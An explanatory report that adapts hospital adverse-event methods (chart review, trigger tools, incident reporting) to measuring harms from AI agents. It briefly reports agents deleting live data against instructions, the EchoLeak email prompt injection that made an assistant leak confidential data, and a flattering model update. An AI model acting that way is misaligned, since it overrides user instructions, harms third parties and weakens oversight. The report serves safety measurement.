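# Counting and Classifying Harms from Deployed AI Agents with the Methods of Hospital Adverse Event Studies

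## Adverse events in hospitals and their counterparts in agent logs

An adverse event is a harm that medical care, rather than the patient's illness, causes or contributes to. Since the 1970s, researchers have estimated how often such events happen by having trained staff read large samples of patients' charts for signs of injury. The early studies informed debates about malpractice insurance. Later ones have served hospitals that want to know how much harm they do, how severe it is and how much of it they could prevent.

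The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things like run commands, edit files or send messages. Each session, one continuous piece of work for a user, leaves a log of the user's requests, the agent's actions and the results. Some logs contain harms, such as deleted data or a broken website. No published study appears to have run the full hospital procedure on agent logs, and the agent counterparts of these established hospital methods are mostly proposals.

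### Harm, error and near miss

Adverse event research distinguishes harm from error. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines an error as doing something wrong, or failing to do the right thing, in a way that exposes a patient to hazard. An adverse event requires an injury, but it can happen without anyone making a mistake.

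*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), the first report of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, gives a standard example of harm without error. A patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The patient needed the examination and was not at high risk of a stroke, and the doctors performed the procedure in the standard way. The reviewers still counted an adverse event because the procedure probably caused the stroke. The study's second report, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991), found a management error behind only 58 percent of adverse events.

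PSNet defines a near miss as an error that could have injured someone but did not, through early detection or luck. In its example, a nurse offers one patient's pills to the other patient in the room, who notices that they are not his and sends them back. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, gives an example that involves only luck, in which a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin and has no reaction. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), limits "near miss" to events that never reach the patient, so it would классify the refused pills as an "incident". PSNet's wider definition fits agents better because a deletion command that a permission prompt blocks and one that happens to run on an empty folder are both errors that could have done damage.

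*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. In one session, a developer wanted customers to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the configuration of the user pool, the cloud store that holds the customers' accounts, and this made the cloud service replace the pool. According to the developer, the replacement destroyed existing user data, so the change counts as an error with harm. Later in the session, an error message showed that the agent's next change would have deleted the pool again, and the developer told the agent to stop and only plan a recovery. That change was a near miss, meaning an error without harm.

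Tang and colleagues recorded only episodes in which a developer pushed back, so an example of an agent causing harm without error has to be invented. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a security update on a web shop. The agent reads the release notes, makes a backup, runs the tests and gets the user's approval. The update contains an unreported defect, and the shop charges forty customers twice. The customers lost money even though the agent did what a careful engineer would have done. A study has to count both errors and harms to include both these customers and the second attempt on the user pool, which caused no harm.

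### A hospital study from start to finish

In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out to give a current estimate of harm in American hospitals, three decades after the Harvard study. They drew a random sample of 2,809 admissions from 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Because the sample was random, the share of harmed patients in it can be used to estimate the share among all the admissions it came from. Complaints and lawsuits can't provide that estimate, however many are collected.

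According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, nine nurses read the records and flagged admissions with a possible adverse event. They looked for triggers, which are signs in a record that earlier research had linked to harm, and also reviewed the records more generally. Eight physicians then read the nurses' summaries and decided whether an adverse event had occurred, what type it was, how severe it was and whether better care could have prevented it. Researchers call this second stage adjudication. Having nurses screen the records first saves time for the physicians, who are scarcer. In the Harvard study, which also used two stages, the first-stage readers passed on only about a quarter of the records.

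The physicians confirmed at least one adverse event in 23.6 percent of admissions. Some patients had several, for a total of 978 events. Drugs accounted for 39.0 percent of them, surgery and other procedures for 30.4 percent, nursing care (falls and pressure ulcers, for instance) for 15.0 percent, and infections for 11.9 percent. The physicians graded 316 events as serious or worse, meaning that the harm required a substantial intervention, led to a long recovery, or was life-threatening or fatal. They judged 222 of the 978 events preventable. Seven patients died, and the physicians considered one of those deaths preventable.

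The headline rate falls quickly as the criteria for counting an event get stricter. Preventable events occurred in 6.8 percent of admissions, and events that were both preventable and serious or worse occurred in 1.0 percent, or 29 admissions. These figures all describe the same patients, so anyone who quotes "one in four" or "one in a hundred" from the study has to say which harms the number covers.

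The study has two weaknesses that matter for any imitation of it. The physicians' agreement about adverse events was only fair. The reviewers also traced just 10 adverse events to errors in clinical reasoning, a number that is surely too low according to NEJM Journal Watch, a research digest for clinicians. Reviewers can miss such errors because a chart contains little evidence of a diagnosis that nobody considered.

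### Why the rate was 3.7 percent in 1991

The Harvard Medical Practice Study had produced a far smaller figure, estimating that 3.7 percent of admissions involved an adverse event. Brennan and colleagues used 30,121 records from 1984, drawn from 51 hospitals in New York State. Nurses and records analysts screened the records against 18 criteria, and two physicians independently reviewed each one that met at least one criterion.

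The adverse event rate was 3.7 percent in the 1991 study and 23.6 percent in the 2023 study, but this difference doesn't show that hospital care became six times as dangerous, mainly because the two teams counted different things and searched for them differently. Brennan and colleagues (1991) counted an injury only if it prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. Bates and colleagues (2023) also counted temporary harm if it required extra monitoring or treatment. A drug rash that clears up after a day of treatment counts under the 2023 definition, but it counts under the 1991 definition only if it delays the patient's discharge.

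The definition of harm alone can roughly halve the measured rate. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), from the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that 25 percent of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2018 suffered some harm. Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. For the same patients, the rate was 12 percent under a narrower definition that counted only harm that prolonged the stay, was permanent, required life-saving intervention or led to death.

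Twelve percent is still about double the 5.9 percent that Brennan and colleagues found among patients aged 65 and older, so the difference in definition does not explain the whole gap. Adverse events are also easier to find now, because hospitals keep electronic records and have better means of detecting infections, and reviewers look for types of event that the Harvard team did not. The patients have changed too. Mass General Brigham's *Findings from the SafeCare Study Underscore Importance of Patient Safety*, a release from the hospital group that led the 2023 study, notes that much complex care has moved out of hospitals, which leaves the sickest people in the beds. In the other direction, the Harvard team counted injuries from earlier care that came to light during the stay, while Bates and colleagues left out events already present on admission, which they thought may have made their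 rates conservative, as Fierce Healthcare reported. With so many differences between the studies, we cannot tell from the two figures whether harm has increased or decreased.

Measuring a trend requires using the same method each time. The HHS Office of Inspector General planned its 2018 study to repeat its earlier one, and found that the share of harmed patients was 27 percent in October 2008 and 25 percent ten years later. Those two figures are much better evidence of the direction of hospital safety than 3.7 and 23.6 percent are.

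### From charts to logs

Most parts of the hospital design have an obvious counterpart in the study of agents.

| Hospital study | Proposed agent study | Role in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Session | The unit that researchers sample |
| Chart | Log | The evidence |
| Nurse | First-stage reader, human or model | Flags possible harms |
| Physician | Adjudicator | Confirms, classifies and grades them |
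| Injury to the patient | Loss to the user or a third party | The thing counted |

Tang and colleagues' study is the closest existing work to this design, and it also used two stages. A language model read each session and extracted 29,896 candidate episodes of what they call misalignment, then in a second pass kept the 16,118 that the evidence in the log supported. Human experts checked samples of the output. But the study looked for breakdowns between developer and agent that the developer complained about, which are closer to errors than to adverse events, and nobody judged whether they were preventable.

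Agent logs differ from hospital charts in several ways, and in one respect a good log is the better record, because it shows harmless errors as plainly as harmful ones. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a full activity log as containing the prompts, the outside material the agent read, the model's reasoning traces, its actions and its outputs, with timestamps. A chart contains what busy staff wrote down, and Brennan and colleagues thought it a poor source on negligence that injures nobody.

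Actual logs often fall short of this. Of the candidate episodes that Tang and colleagues rejected, 36 percent were claims that an agent had failed to do something it might well have done outside the recorded chat. Logs may also be missing. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If someone discovers a harm after two months, there may be no log left to study.

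Agent logs have a bigger gap in what happened after the agent acted. Hospital staff record a patient's condition for days; in the 2023 study, the average stay was four days for patients without an adverse event and nine for patients with one. An agent's session ends when the user stops typing. In 90.67 percent of episodes, including the deleted user pool, Tang and colleagues could not tell from the conversation whether the problem was ever resolved.

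The Harvard team faced a milder form of this difficulty, since some injuries surface only after discharge. They counted every adverse event discovered during the sampled stay, including those caused by earlier care, so that the earlier injuries stood in for the later ones the reviewers could not see. Researchers could try the same with agents by counting the damage that a user discovers in a sampled session, even when a previous session on the same project caused it. This method would still miss damage that users never bring back to an agent.

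A hospital chart belongs to the patient who may have been injured, but an agent log belongs to the user, who may not be the person harmed. The customers whose accounts vanished, for example, never appear in the session, and the only evidence of their loss is an angry message from the developer. A reviewer who looks only for harm to the user would record that case as some hours of lost work.

The Harvard team used the phrase "rather than the underlying disease" to separate injury from illness, and studies of agents need a substitute for that phrase too. Software is often faulty before an agent touches it, so the adjudicator has to determine whether the agent caused a fault or it was already there. A log that starts in the middle of a troubled project may not show this.

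### Numerators, denominators and rates

A rate is the number of events divided by the number of occasions on which an event could have occurred. A count of eleven destroyed databases might be alarming or reassuring, depending on whether agents had worked through a thousand sessions or ten million.

Hospital researchers use several fractions side by side. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, set them out as follows:

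- Events per 100 admissions = (number of events ÷ number of admissions) × 100
- Events per 1,000 patient-days = (number of events ÷ number of days in hospital) × 1,000
- Share of admissions with an event = admissions with at least one event ÷ all admissions

For Bates and colleagues, the first formula gives 978 ÷ 2,809 × 100, or 34.8 events per 100 admissions, while 23.6 percent of admissions had an event. The two figures differ because one patient can have several events. Eggenschwiler and colleagues pooled 54 studies and found 30.0 events per 100 admissions, but they calculated that another similar study could find anywhere from 5.4 to 164.7. Part of that spread comes from which patients each study includes. *Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings* (2024) applied a similar review to surgical patients only and found that 38.0 percent had an adverse event.

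Tang and colleagues report 16,118 episodes in 20,574 agent sessions, which the same calculation converts to 78 per 100 sessions. In nine out of ten episodes, however, the developer lost only effort and trust. There were 1,372 episodes that damaged a system, or 6.7 per 100 sessions, and 11 in which the damage was hard to reverse, or about 5 per 10,000 sessions. None of these is an adverse event rate in the hospital sense, because they all omit harms that drew no complaint.

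The choice of denominator can also change a comparison. Tang and colleagues report 0.132 episodes per user message for agents inside a code editor and 0.051 for agents on the command line, a ratio of about 2.6. The difference per session is smaller because command-line sessions run longer. Working back from the published percentages gives roughly 85 episodes per 100 editor sessions and 68 per 100 command-line sessions, a ratio of 1.25.

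### Three views on how to count

There are three ways to count harms for the numerator of such rates for agents. One is to collect reports from users, companies and the press, as public AI incident databases do. Many US hospitals still rely on voluntary reports alone, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Reports can describe what happened long after a session ended, but they come with no denominator. The second is to adapt the method Bates and colleagues used in hospitals, with reviewers examining a random sample of logs, guided by triggers, and an adjudicator deciding. The third and most ambitious is to have models read every log. Bates told The Hospitalist that electronic tools now make it possible to measure harm for all patients, and Tang and colleagues suggest running their pipeline continuously on live sessions.

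Which of these deserves trust depends on questions that hospitals have debated for decades. The most basic is what counts as a harm, since the agent figures above fall from 78 to under 7 per 100 sessions when wasted effort is excluded. Another is how much near misses, which are common in reports and logs, reveal about the rarer events that do damage. Sampling and adjudication also depend on reviewers reaching the same verdict on the same log and being able to tell which harms a reasonable safeguard would have prevented. If the benchmark tests that developers run before release predicted the rate of harm in real use, much of the counting would be unnecessary.

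## The case for collecting reports of harm

The simplest way to learn about harms from AI agents is to ask people who come across them to report them to a central office. US agencies have collected reports about medicines, vehicles and flights this way for decades. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for all general-purpose AI, including agents. A government office would define the events it wants to hear about, and developers, businesses and users would report them.

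### Why reports might succeed where tests fail

Before release, a developer can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and many failures depend on where and how people use the system. A reporting office can collect reports of harm without a list of dangers in advance. American drug companies have had to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1962. The FDA's reporting systems have revealed problems including faulty devices, unexpected drug reactions and confusing labels.

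Hardly anyone would have thought to test in advance for the chain of events that deleted the user pool, but the developer who lost the accounts could describe it in a few sentences.

Reports would also give regulators facts that only companies hold. Gailmard and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose warnings about AI and biological weapons rest on unpublished internal studies. Listed companies describe AI risks in their financial filings, but in general terms and largely at their own discretion. An actual event triggers an adverse event report, so the company has less choice about what to disclose.

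Collecting reports also costs less than licensing, audits or active monitoring, which all require staff and equipment from the start. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million for 2024, when Amazon alone was putting $4 billion into Anthropic. A reporting office relies on other people to notice harm, and it can use existing channels, so that a failure of AI in a medical device goes to the FDA and one in an aircraft goes to the aviation reporting system. The savings shrink if the office has to investigate each report, because investigating a report costs much more than receiving it.

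Collecting reports can also help find rare harms. If hard-to-reverse damage is as rare as in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions, a random sample the size of the 2023 hospital study would contain only one or two cases. An office that accepts reports about any session could learn of many more, if users notice the damage and report it.

### Who should report what

Gailmard and colleagues list six things that the designers of a reporting system have to specify:

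- **Reportable events:** what people must report, and what they may report if they wish.
- **Information and process:** what a report contains and how to submit it.
- **Reporting entities:** who has the duty to report and who has the option.
- **Timeline:** how soon the report is due.
- **Information sharing:** who receives the report and what they use it for.
- **Penalties and protections:** what happens to those who stay silent, and what shields those who speak up.

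One recommendation is a reporting system with two tiers. Reporting would be mandatory for a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and this duty would fall mainly on model developers, who know most about how the models work. Reports of lesser harms would be voluntary, as would reports from users and from businesses that build on the models.

The case for a narrow reporting duty is that a broad one would bury serious events under trivial ones. If an office required a report of every episode like those Tang and colleagues counted, it would soon have millions of reports, most of them about nothing worse than a developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Gailmard and colleagues concede that a narrow list could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms. They suggest starting with few categories and reviewing them regularly, as the FDA did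 with Sentinel, its programme for monitoring the safety of medical products.

Companies also need a reason to report events that could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. In aviation, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People who report their own mistakes are protected from FAA penalties, including suspension of a pilot's certificate, and the public sees only anonymised reports. Gailmard and colleagues propose similar protection for AI companies that report promptly, unless they were wilfully negligent.

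### What a report on an agent has to contain

A sentence such as "the agent deleted the database" shows that a harm occurred but doesn't help prevent the next one. Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three types of causal factor, using a method adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation.

System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more access than the task requires, or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. The agent may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good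 one badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to sort failures, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

One harm can involve all three. In the user pool case, an investigator might ask whether the scaffolding should have required confirmation before a destructive change (system), whether the user needed to give the agent permission to replace the pool (context), and whether the agent failed to understand what the new setting would do (cognition). The answers suggest repairs by different people, since the agent's developer can add a confirmation step and the user can withdraw the permission.

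To test such suspicions, Ezell and colleagues want activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools. Because logs often contain private data, the researchers separate what should go into a report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with timestamps |
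| System documentation | Exact model and system version, public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training details and a record of changes between versions |
| Tool information | Name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, shows the need for the private material. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send confidential data to an attacker. Public advisories explain what could happen, and Ezell and colleagues could infer from them that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as suspect and complied anyway. The model's reasoning traces might help settle the question, although they don't always match the process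 that produced the action.

Even complete information may not identify a cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had access to everything on Ezell and colleagues' list but could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, which looked beneficial separately, had together caused the problem.

### Public collections of AI incidents

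Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from public sources. The AI Incident Database groups press articles and other public reports about the same event into a single entry. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor clusters news stories and covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. MIT's AI Incident Tracker reclassifies the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and type of risk, so its totals don't independently confirm those of the database.

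These collections rarely contain logs, system details or tool information, so they show broad patterns better than causes. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents with the same kind of autonomous vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A coarse classification could file both as collisions with similar injuries and technical causes, and an engineer would learn little from it.

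### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a collection of incidents specifically involving AI agents. They looked for events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, and found 602 candidates by searching 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press. A curator compared possible duplicates and merged 115 of them, which left 487 records. Each record has a link to a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

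Most usefully, the registry separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that harm was possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues code that event as realised harm, but they code EchoLeak as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

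The share of records with realised harm depends heavily on how an event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues then narrowed the collection to cases in which a generative AI system itself took the action. This excluded, for example, attacks in which the AI was only the target, cases in which a person acted on bad advice from a model, and failures of autonomous machines that don't use generative AI. Of the 336 records that remained, 81 (24 percent) involved realised harm.

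The share of records with realised harm depends on which websites the collection includes, even when the agents' behaviour is the same. The largest source, a security research site called Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Removing it raises the share from 24 to 31 percent. Removing each of the ten largest sources in turn gives shares between 23 and 31 percent, and removing all ten gives 40 percent.

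For this reason Kumar and colleagues refuse to call the 24 percent a failure rate. It is a share of published records, not of sessions. If security researchers published another 336 demonstrations next month, the share would fall to 12 percent even if agents caused as much harm as before. Safeguards that work also seldom make the news. An event's size doesn't affect the count either, and one record covers an episode with more than 30,000 downloads of a software package.

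Such figures can easily mislead. Autonomy may well increase risk, for example, but the registry's records cannot establish it. Realised harm appears in 8 percent of the records about assistants and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents, but the two groups contain different mixes of records. Disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve realised harm, make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. Among failures without an attacker, realised harm appears in all 4 of the assistant records and 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones.

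A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not measure whether two people would independently agree. The team also discloses that its employer sells security products for agents, which is another reason for caution about the classifications.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting of severe AI incidents has begun in the United States. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. The table compares the two laws on the six points that Gailmard and colleagues list. It uses the archived copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)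 Act*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Events | "Critical safety incidents" | The same definition |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same |
| Who reports | Frontier developers must; the public may | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
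| Sharing | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | For large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that covers only the largest training runs. All frontier developers have a duty to report, whatever their revenue. California also protects employees who raise concerns about critical safety risks (CalMatters, 2025). Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration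 Center* page.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or theft or alteration of them, without permission and with death or bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

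Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. Deceiving the developer is the only item on the list that requires no harm, so the two states do make one kind of near miss reportable.

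Almost all the agent harms described so far fall below these thresholds. These laws don't require anyone to report the deleted user pool, the Replit database or a web shop that charges forty customers twice. On a plain reading of the property threshold, an agent could destroy data worth $900 million without triggering the duty to report, as long as nobody got hurt. If an agent emailed a clinic's patient records to a stranger, the incident would probably fall outside these laws too. Other laws might apply, since Gailmard and colleagues note that by 2022 all 50 states required businesses to tell people about breaches of their personal data.

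The duty also falls on the company that trained the model. A business that builds an agent on someone else's model has no obligation under either law, even though it is often better placed to see the damage. The model's developer may never find out, especially if it has agreed to store no logs for that customer.

Reporting requirements are spreading. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November 2026, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

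The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harms. Gailmard and colleagues describe a duty to notify authorities of serious incidents and malfunctions that cause harm or violate fundamental rights, which could include a serious privacy breach with no physical injury. A 2025 draft of the Act's code of practice called for developers of the most capable models to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyze its root causes. This is much closer to what Ezell and colleagues recommend than California's "short and plain statement" is. When Ezell and colleagues made their recommendation, however, the EU had not yet explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

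### The missing denominator

The main objection to relying on reports is that nobody can turn them into a rate. The number of reports an office can expect is

reports = sessions × harms per session × share of harms reported

The office sees only the number of reports, which can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose it receives 40 reports about agent A, which ran 4 million sessions, and 10 about agent B, which ran 1 million. Suppose also that users report 20 percent of A's harms and 2 percent of B's, perhaps because A's developer provides a prominent reporting button. Then A caused 200 harms, or 50 per million sessions, and B caused 500 harms, or 500 per million. B's rate of harm is ten times A's, even though the office received four times as many reports about A.

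Developers could supply the number of sessions. The share of harms reported is harder to obtain, because the office has no record of unreported harms. Hospitals learned that voluntary reports miss most adverse events only by searching for the events in another way. The share also varies with publicity, regulation and the company's openness. Kumar and colleagues point out that vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in a registry like theirs, so ranking companies by the number of records could penalise the most candid ones.

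Defenders of reporting can reply that its purpose is to discover kinds of harm. NASA warns that its aviation reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common, but the system has still helped to improve safety. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists and to start work on a fix. The registry's 92 failures with no attacker, which Kumar and colleagues found without needing a denominator, reveal a class of events that a benchmark consisting only of attacks would miss.

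This reply is convincing, but Gailmard and colleagues also hope that reports will show when a harm is less common than people feared, so that governments can avoid unnecessary rules. Reports alone can't show this, because a short list may mean few harms or few reporters. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that usage statistics are essential for judging the size of a risk. A mandatory system for severe events that are hard to hide, combined with session counts from developers, would come closest to producing a rate of harm. The reports that California and New York require include no usage figures.

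People can report a harm only after they recognise it and connect it with an agent. The owner of a deleted database will usually do both. But if an agent leaves a subtle flaw in a payment system, the flaw may surface months later as an ordinary software bug, and nobody will think to report it to an AI incident office.

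## The case for reviewing a sample of logs with triggers

People don't report harms they don't recognise, but those harms may leave traces in the record. For example, naloxone reverses the effects of opioids, so a hospital patient who receives it has probably had too much of a painkiller. A nurse can find the naloxone in the patient's chart in seconds, even if nobody reported the overdose. Hospitals can search a random sample of charts for triggers like this one without reading every page. Researchers could do the same with agent logs by drawing a random sample of sessions, searching them for signs of trouble, and having a person judge whether the agent did any harm.

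### How the Global Trigger Tool works

The idea of using such clues dates from 1974. The most widely used version today is the Global Trigger Tool, which the IHI developed in 2003. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, give the procedure:

1. Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten records at random from adult patients who stayed at least 24 hours and have since left or died. The records must be closed, meaning that staff have finished the discharge summary and the coding.
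2. Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately search each record for triggers from a list of 53. They spend at most 20 minutes on a record.
3. When reviewers find a trigger, they read the relevant part of the record to see whether care harmed the patient. If it did not, they go on to look for other triggers.
4. The two reviewers compare their findings and agree on a list of harms, with a severity grade for each.
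5. A physician goes through the list with them and has the final word, but does not normally read the records.
6. The team works out the number of harms per 1,000 patient-days and per 100 admissions, and the share of admissions with a harm, and plots the figures over time.

A trigger is only a reason to look more closely. One of the 53 triggers is a blood test showing that the patient's blood clots far too slowly. The reviewer then checks the notes for bleeding, and if the patient did not bleed, there was no adverse event. A few triggers, such as an infection caught in hospital, are harms in themselves. Reviewers also count any harm they find without a trigger. Resar, in *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool*, puts these at about 20 percent of the harms reviewers find.

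Besides saving money, the time limit helps keep the sample random. In early tests, reviewers tended to choose thinner charts, which belong to patients with short stays, so the sample was no longer random. With a 20-minute limit, a thick chart takes no longer to review than a thin one. Reviewers will miss some harms in the thick charts, but Griffin and Resar accept this because they want a rate that a hospital can follow over time, not a complete list of injuries. A rate based on ten records is very unsteady, so they advise hospitals to wait for at least 12 of the two-week results before drawing conclusions.

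Reviewers also wait until at least 30 days after the patient's discharge, because a return to hospital within that time is a trigger. An agent study could copy the delay and check whether the user came back to the same project to repair damage. But it would need a special arrangement to keep the logs, because a company that deletes logs after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, would have deleted them by the time the review began.

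The tool leaves out most harm from care that staff failed to give. Reviewers count a stroke caused by bleeding from a blood-thinning drug, but not a stroke that occurs because doctors neglected a patient's high blood pressure. Under the same rule, researchers would count the harm when an agent wipes a disk, but not when an agent fails to mention that the backups have stopped working. They could reasonably choose a different rule for agents, as long as they state it, because the choice of rule changes the count.

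### Three methods on the same patients

The best-known evidence for the tool comes from Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. They looked for adverse events in 795 patient records from three large American hospitals, using the Global Trigger Tool, each hospital's voluntary reporting system, and Patient Safety Indicators, which a computer calculates from the administrative codes that hospitals assign at discharge. Altogether, they found 393 adverse events.

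| Method | Events found in three hospitals | Sensitivity at hospital A | Specificity at hospital A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Administrative codes (Patient Safety Indicators) | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% | 100% |

Classen and colleagues chose these hospitals because they had well-established safety programmes, including reporting systems, yet their staff had reported only about one event in a hundred. A larger set of administrative codes, which the researchers tried only at hospital A, reached a sensitivity of 46.6 percent but also flagged about a tenth of the unharmed patients.

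To measure the tool's sensitivity, a separate physician-led team at hospital A read the complete record of every sampled patient, along with the patient's other health, financial and administrative records. The tool had identified 94.9 percent of the patients whom this fuller review found to have been harmed.

That figure probably shows the tool at its best. It comes from one hospital, and the fuller review could find only harms that somebody had written down. The IHI paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to it. The tool also did less well on the worst outcomes. The three counts in the table add up to 393, so no event appears under two methods. Four of the eight fatal events appear under the tool and the other four under the administrative codes. An automatic search that takes little work can be worth running alongside a careful review, even if it misses most harms.

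*Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 systematic review which concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4 percent of the adverse events that trigger-based reviews find. This is higher than the 1 percent in Classen and colleagues' hospitals, but still very low.

### How well triggers predict harm

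A trigger is useful if it appears often in records with a harm and rarely in records without one. Hospital researchers have published little about how well triggers do this. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025) reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* and found that 66 reported no predictive values. In the rest, the positive predictive value of individual triggers, meaning how often a trigger pointed to a harm when it appeared, ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

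Across ten studies, the Global Trigger Tool as a whole had an average positive predictive value of 54.5 percent, a sensitivity of 86.6 percent and a specificity of 68.2 percent. These figures are rough because they are simple averages and the studies often modified the tool. An earlier review of eight studies found an average positive predictive value of only 30.4 percent.

Resar argues that the accuracy of each trigger matters less than the random sample and the fixed procedure. Reviewers may find the same harm through several triggers, through the discharge codes, or by chance while reading the chart. This is convincing for hospitals, where perhaps a quarter or a third of admissions involve some harm, so any stack of charts will contain plenty of it.

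It is less convincing where harm is rare, as serious harm from agents appears to be. The positive predictive value depends on how common harm is among the records (its prevalence):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the average sensitivity and specificity above and a prevalence of 30 percent, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 54 percent, so about half of flagged charts contain a harm. If harm occurs in only 1 percent of sessions, the same triggers have a value of less than 3 percent, and reviewers would have to read about 37 flagged sessions to find one harm. Triggers for agent logs therefore have to be much more specific than hospital triggers.

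The overall rates that hospitals obtain with trigger tools also vary greatly. The 54 studies that Eggenschwiler and colleagues pooled found between 2.5 and 140 adverse events per 100 admissions. Some of this variation reflects the reviewers' experience. Studies with experienced reviewers found 40.9 events per 100 admissions, and studies with inexperienced reviewers found 12.4. Studies that used a wider definition of an adverse event than the IHI's found 55.3, compared with 29.0 in studies that used the IHI's definition.

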